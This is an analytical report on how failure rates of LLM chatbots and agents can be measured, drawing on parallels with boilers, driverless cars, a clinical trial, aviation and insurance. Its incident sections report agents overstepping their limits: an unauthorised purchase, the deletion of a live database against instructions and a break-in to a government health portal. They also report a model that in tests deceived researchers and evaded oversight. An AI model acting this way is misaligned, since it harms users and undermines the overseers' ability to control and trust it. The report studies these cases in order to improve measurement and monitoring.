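These results don't contradict one another, because the studies used different questions and definitions of failure. A list of candidates, for example, can be free of false statements but omit the one a voter is looking for. Products can also change before a study is finished. Google changed the format of its answers during the research for States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026), so some of the results may describe a version that voters no longer see.

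### Incidents that a test could have missed

Agents' actions are harder to test than chatbots' answers. In February 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31 without his permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying anything. Testers could have sent Operator to a copy of an online shop and used software to count unauthorized purchases. If 300 shopping requests had produced no unauthorized purchases, the rate would probably be below 1%, but that could still mean thousands a month at a million monthly requests. A payment page that required customers to click the button themselves would have prevented all of them.

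A more unusual failure occurred in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an app. He had told the agent to make no changes. To find this fault by testing, Replit would have needed to run many long sessions in which the agent had a database it could delete and an instruction to leave it alone. A review of the agent's permissions would have shown more quickly that it could delete live data. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

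*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026 and accessed public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). To catch this in testing, a tester would have had to foresee that a request for research could lead to a break-in, and build realistic websites with security flaws to see how often it did. Even then, the tests would almost certainly have missed a fault that appears once in a million tasks. Better monitoring was a more realistic safeguard. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays in Canberra.

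### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. It rated two of the last four as critical, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that it did not discover or disclose them until months later. To turn such a count into a failure rate, one needs two more numbers:

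failure rate = published cases / (number of uses × share of cases found and published)

The 19 reported cases are compatible with very different rates, depending on the number of tasks and the share of cases OpenAI found and published. If the cases came from ten million tasks and OpenAI found and published every one, the rate would be about one in 500,000. If it found and published only 1% of them, the rate would be about one in 5,000. With ten billion tasks and complete reporting, the rate would be about one in 500 million.

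The count also depends on the rules for disclosure, so a rise may only mean that OpenAI is disclosing more. Forlini's (2026) *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* reports that six cases published in September were the first under a new framework. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. An ordinary wrong answer about a bill would not appear, however much it cost the customer. The six cases also arose in training or evaluation, so dividing them by the number of tasks that customers gave the agents would not give a failure rate.

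Reports from users have the same weakness. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, analysed 705 failures that people had reported on GitHub while adapting or running three families of open models. Qwen accounted for 449 of them, Llama for 170 and DeepSeek for 86. As Yu and colleagues point out, these counts depend on each family's popularity, release dates and community size, so they don't show that Qwen is five times less reliable than DeepSeek. Dividing by a convenient measure of popularity can make the comparison more misleading. DeepSeek's repositories had about five times as many stars (GitHub's bookmarks) as Qwen's, so Qwen had about 25 times as many failures per star, but many of the people who starred a repository may never have run the model.

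Crashes made up 61% of the reported failures. A crash is impossible to miss, while a user may never notice a plausible wrong answer, so the true share of wrong answers is probably higher than the reports suggest. (Databases of invented legal citations have a similar gap.)

### Companies that do measure

Some deployments have measured error rates. In the review of Penda's alerts, experts judged 4% unsafe or inappropriate. If those alerts were a random sample, the true rate was between about 3% and 5%. The tool performs a single task, the reviewers could see each patient's record, and the alerts came from real visits. OpenAI's counts of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT traffic show that error rates can also be measured for a general-purpose product, at least for faults that OpenAI's grader can detect.

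Tests can also stop a release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Because shelving a flagship model is expensive, the decision is good evidence that at least one developer acts on its test results.

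The decision is weaker evidence about the models that pass, because internal tests reveal only faults common enough to appear in them. A model that misbehaved once in a million tasks could have passed the same tests. The decision also concerned the model itself, not the products built on it. A carrier that builds a billing assistant on OpenAI's next model still has to measure how often the assistant gives wrong advice about bills.

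### Known, bounded and unknown odds

Current practice can be sorted by the evidence a company has about its own system.

| Odds | Evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Known | People grade a random sample of real outputs from the current version | Penda's alerts; the insurance team's random checks, if it records the results |
| Roughly bounded | Tests on questions close to real ones, or records of how often reviewers reject an output | Chatbots' answers on voting rules; agents whose staff approve each action and log their decisions |
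| Unknown | A small test set, complaints, or a list of incidents | Agents with broad permissions on the open web; most assistants whose owners check only complaints |

Many of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied probably belong in the second or third row. Limited permissions and human approval can make deployment sensible by reducing the harm from a failure, but they aren't evidence of how often the agent fails. An agent that can only draft reports for engineers may be wrong 1% or 30% of the time.

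One system can also belong in two rows. Penda knows roughly how often its alerts are unsafe, but a review of 1,000 alerts cannot measure the rate of a fatal error that occurs once in 100,000. OpenAI can estimate how often ChatGPT misbehaves in common ways to within a small factor, but the probability that one of its agents breaks into another government portal is unknown, at least to outsiders.

Many companies could learn how often common failures occur, at little cost, by having staff grade about 1,000 random conversations with each new model.

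## How other technologies came to have known failure rates

People relied on steam boilers, cars and aircraft long before anyone could say how often they would fail. Boilers are the closest parallel to LLMs, because they came into wide use while engineers still held mistaken theories about why they exploded.

### Steam boilers

Leveson's essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), compares boilers with software. James Watt used low-pressure steam in his engines and opposed higher pressures as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run, but the boilers were not strong enough for them. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

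Engineers fitted boilers with safety valves, and with lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, partly because nobody fully understood what happened inside a boiler and partly because operators overrode the devices to get more work done. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia then spent six years studying explosions, with the US government's first grant for technological research. Its reports disproved several popular theories and gave guidelines for building safer boilers. In 1852 Congress passed a law that reduced accidents on steamboats, though *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a controversy over one device introduced under it. Boilers on land stayed unregulated for longer, until insurers and engineering societies set standards for them. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain.

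Leveson attributes Britain's better record to the enforcement of high standards. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, which covers boilers on land, gives a more complicated account. Recorded explosions killed about 71 people a year in the 1860s and about 31 a year from 1882 to 1885, although many more boilers were in use by then. Most of this decline came before Parliament passed its first law on these boilers in 1882, and the law provided only for investigations after an explosion. Private associations had offered inspections since 1855, but in 1870 they covered fewer than a fifth of boilers. Bartrip thinks stronger steel, better construction, private inspection and more careful owners may all have contributed, but cannot say how much each one did.

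For the first few decades, using a boiler was gambling in Knight's sense of acting on unknown odds. By 1870, witnesses to a parliamentary committee estimated that Britain had between 100,000 and 200,000 boilers, and records showed about 48 explosions a year over the previous decade, or a yearly risk of roughly one in 2,000 to one in 4,000 per boiler. People could work this out by counting, without a complete theory of explosions. But owners could learn little from the average about a particular boiler, which might be new or badly corroded, and engineers could not learn from it how to prevent explosions.

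The comparison with boilers therefore suggests that LLM safeguards may not work if engineers design them without knowing the causes of failure, and that failure rates can become known before anyone fully understands those causes. But LLMs may not follow the same path, because boilers were easier to study. Boiler designs changed over decades, so an inspector could learn from thousands of similar boilers, while LLM providers replace their models within months. The National Research Council points out that evidence about one software system rarely applies to another.

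Companies can collect failure data on LLMs faster than Victorian engineers could on boilers. They can log every conversation and run thousands of tests overnight, while the engineers had to wait for boilers to burst.

Leveson advised keeping critical software simple and adding complexity slowly. One Canadian nuclear plant had a shutdown program of about 6,000 lines, short enough for engineers to verify, while the Sizewell B shutdown system had 100,000. Nobody can make an LLM that simple, but companies can follow the advice for the software that limits what the LLM may do.

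### Counting miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. A single death would raise this to about 435 million miles. If the fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving day and night with 100 cars.

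Butler and Finelli had reached similar conclusions about flight software, but car fleets can get around the problem by measuring their injury rate, which takes much less time because injuries are far more common than deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

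The table shows the number of crashes behind several such comparisons, calculated from the published reductions. The last column gives the uncertainty from the number of driverless crashes, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

| Type of crash | Driverless miles | Expected of human drivers | Driverless crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 220 million | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
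| Any injury | 270 million | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 270 million | 94 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Any crash people would normally report to the police | 50 million | 200 | 64 | 68% | 59% to 75% |

The figures for serious crashes come from Waymo's *From the road* (2026). By September the company was claiming a 95% reduction, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The last row comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Its smaller reduction also covers minor crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Because the two teams used different data and methods, their close agreement is good evidence that the reduction is real.

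Waymo's results also became more detailed as the miles accumulated. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that after 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues could compare overall crash rates with human benchmarks, and found 80% fewer crashes with injuries. After 56.7 million miles, they could separate eleven types of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

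The comparison is imperfect, partly because human drivers don't report every crash, while operators of driverless cars must report theirs to the federal government. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) identify these differences in reporting as the main difficulty. The institute also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement (Safe Home Alabama, 2026). Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the results are weak evidence of how safely they would drive on country roads.

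Results also vary between cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. That is weak evidence by itself, since cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result.

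Waymo updates its software too, so its total covers many versions. But at 4 million miles a week, a new version would cover 52 million miles in three months. Human drivers would have about 200 injury crashes over that distance. If the new version had 35, Waymo would know the version's injury crash rate to within about a third, but almost nothing about its death rate. LLM companies face the same limit with each new model.

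### Running a controlled trial

States already keep records of human crashes, so researchers had something to compare Waymo with. Medical researchers often have to create a comparison by assigning patients at random. Gommers and colleagues reported one such trial, of about 106,000 Swedish women, in The Lancet in January 2026. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, a specialised image-reading system (not an LLM) scored each scan for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

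In one trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results showed that AI reduced their reading work by 44%. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which may include tumours that the screening missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 12% fewer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, but it did rule out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

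Random assignment is a strong design because, apart from the use of the system, the two groups differ only by chance. If hospitals had chosen whether to use the system, the better-run ones might have adopted it first and made it look better than it was. But even among 106,000 women there were only 175 interval cancers, and the results came almost five years after the first enrolment, by which time an LLM provider would have replaced its model several times.

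Trials of LLMs are quicker when the outcome appears soon. In the trial at Penda's clinics, whether a patient's treatment had failed could be determined after only 14 days, though the trial did not settle whether the tool helped. A mobile carrier could randomly assign billing disputes to staff or its LLM assistant and have the results within weeks. It would also learn how often its own staff make mistakes, which few companies know.

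### Certifying a design

Aviation has the strictest target, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which regulators derived from accident records. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. For new designs, regulators wanted no more than one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures in an aircraft could cause a catastrophe, and divided the allowance equally among them.

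Manufacturers cannot test for a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so they have to argue from the design. Suppose a control channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If a second, equally reliable channel fails independently of the first, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. Engineers can test each channel enough to support the 100,000-hour figure, but they also have to show that no single event, such as a fire or a power cut, could disable both.

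This argument doesn't work for software faults, because copies of the same software share them. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, therefore sets no failure rate for software. It requires more rigorous development and checking as the consequences of failure get worse. For the most critical software, every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* criticises the same test in the standard's previous version as extremely costly, with unproven benefits. It favours direct evidence that a system has the critical properties its developers claim. Certification therefore gives good reasons to expect a low failure rate, but the rate is measured later, from millions of flights and the investigation of accidents.

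Neural networks fit these rules badly. A network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement. A single test may run every line of its code, because the code mostly multiplies and adds. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval. The agency opened a consultation on its first detailed proposal for machine-learning rules in November 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates models that stay fixed from models that continue to learn, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. Neither the guidance nor the roadmap provides a way to show that an LLM meets the target of one failure in a billion hours.

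### Which of these exist for language models

The European Union's AI Act is the nearest thing to certification for LLMs. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The article sets no minimum accuracy, so a provider could declare 90% and comply if that is appropriate to the system's purpose. Its main benefit may be giving buyers a figure to check against their own cases.

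The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. One reason was that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed their deadline for the technical standards that would explain what the duties mean in practice. The billing assistant from the earlier example would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, while the dosing adviser probably would.

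The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the largest models the same time to report critical safety incidents. Both laws are aimed at severe harm, and even severe harm may be underreported. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* cites an estimate that hospitals and manufacturers reported perhaps one in 40 medical device failures.

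Calculating a failure rate from incident reports also requires a measure of how much the technology was used in the same setting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combined reports about driverless cars with the miles that companies drove in California. The number of incidents hardly changed over time, while incidents per mile seemed to fall, although neither trend was statistically significant. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers. But the two rates are not really comparable, because the incidents came from several places and included near misses, while the miles came only from California. For LLMs, providers keep the usage data in private logs. A law requiring them to publish the number of tasks and incidents for each model version and type of use would add little burden and make incident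 reports far more useful.

### What an insurance price shows

Some insurers have moved to exclude AI risks, while others have begun to cover them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with an audit against its own standard for AI agents.

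The price of insuring Waymo's driverless cars comes close to showing that somebody knows the odds of a claim, because an insurer can base the premium on claims records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers, and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

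When the cars move to a new city, the insurer has to decide how far the old figures still apply. Actuaries handle this with a credibility weight:

estimate = Z · (rate in the new use) + (1 − Z) · (rate in earlier uses), where Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the amount of experience in the new use. The constant k is small when failure rates differ a lot between uses, so old experience then counts for less. Suppose a carrier's assistant failed in 1.5% of conversations in earlier markets and in 4% of its first 500 conversations in a new one. If k is 1,500, then Z is 0.25 and the estimate is about 2.1%. The same formula could combine results from successive versions of a model, but someone would first have to measure how much failure rates vary between versions.

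Most AI insurance policies have no such record behind them. A premium of $30,000 for a policy that pays $1 million suggests that the insurer puts the chance of a full payout below 3% a year. But most failures never become claims, because the customer has to notice the error, lose money and seek compensation from the company, and the policy has to cover the loss. A 3% chance of a full payout would correspond to 300 failures a year if one failure in 10,000 led to a full payout, and to 3,000 if one in 100,000 did. The premium is therefore weak evidence of how often the system fails. Insurers can also sell cover without a good estimate of the odds by capping payouts to limit their losses.

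An insurer might refuse to cover a risk even if it knew the odds and the size of the loss exactly, because many losses could come at once. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the odds are unknown. Imagine 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year, and the total would exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a $1 billion loss one year in a hundred.

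The history of boiler insurance suggests that inspection may matter more than the price of the policy. Bartrip found that British factory owners often bought a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, mainly to get cheap inspections. The Manchester association that started the inspections at first refused to sell insurance because it thought cover would make owners careless. Insurers could refuse to renew a policy on a dangerous boiler but could not shut it down, and some owners kept using theirs. Inspected boilers had good safety records, but owners who paid for inspection tended to be careful anyway. Companies that buy AI insurance could likewise have a low claims rate because they were already careful. To find out whether audits themselves reduce failures, an insurer would have to compare failure rates at similar companies with and without them.
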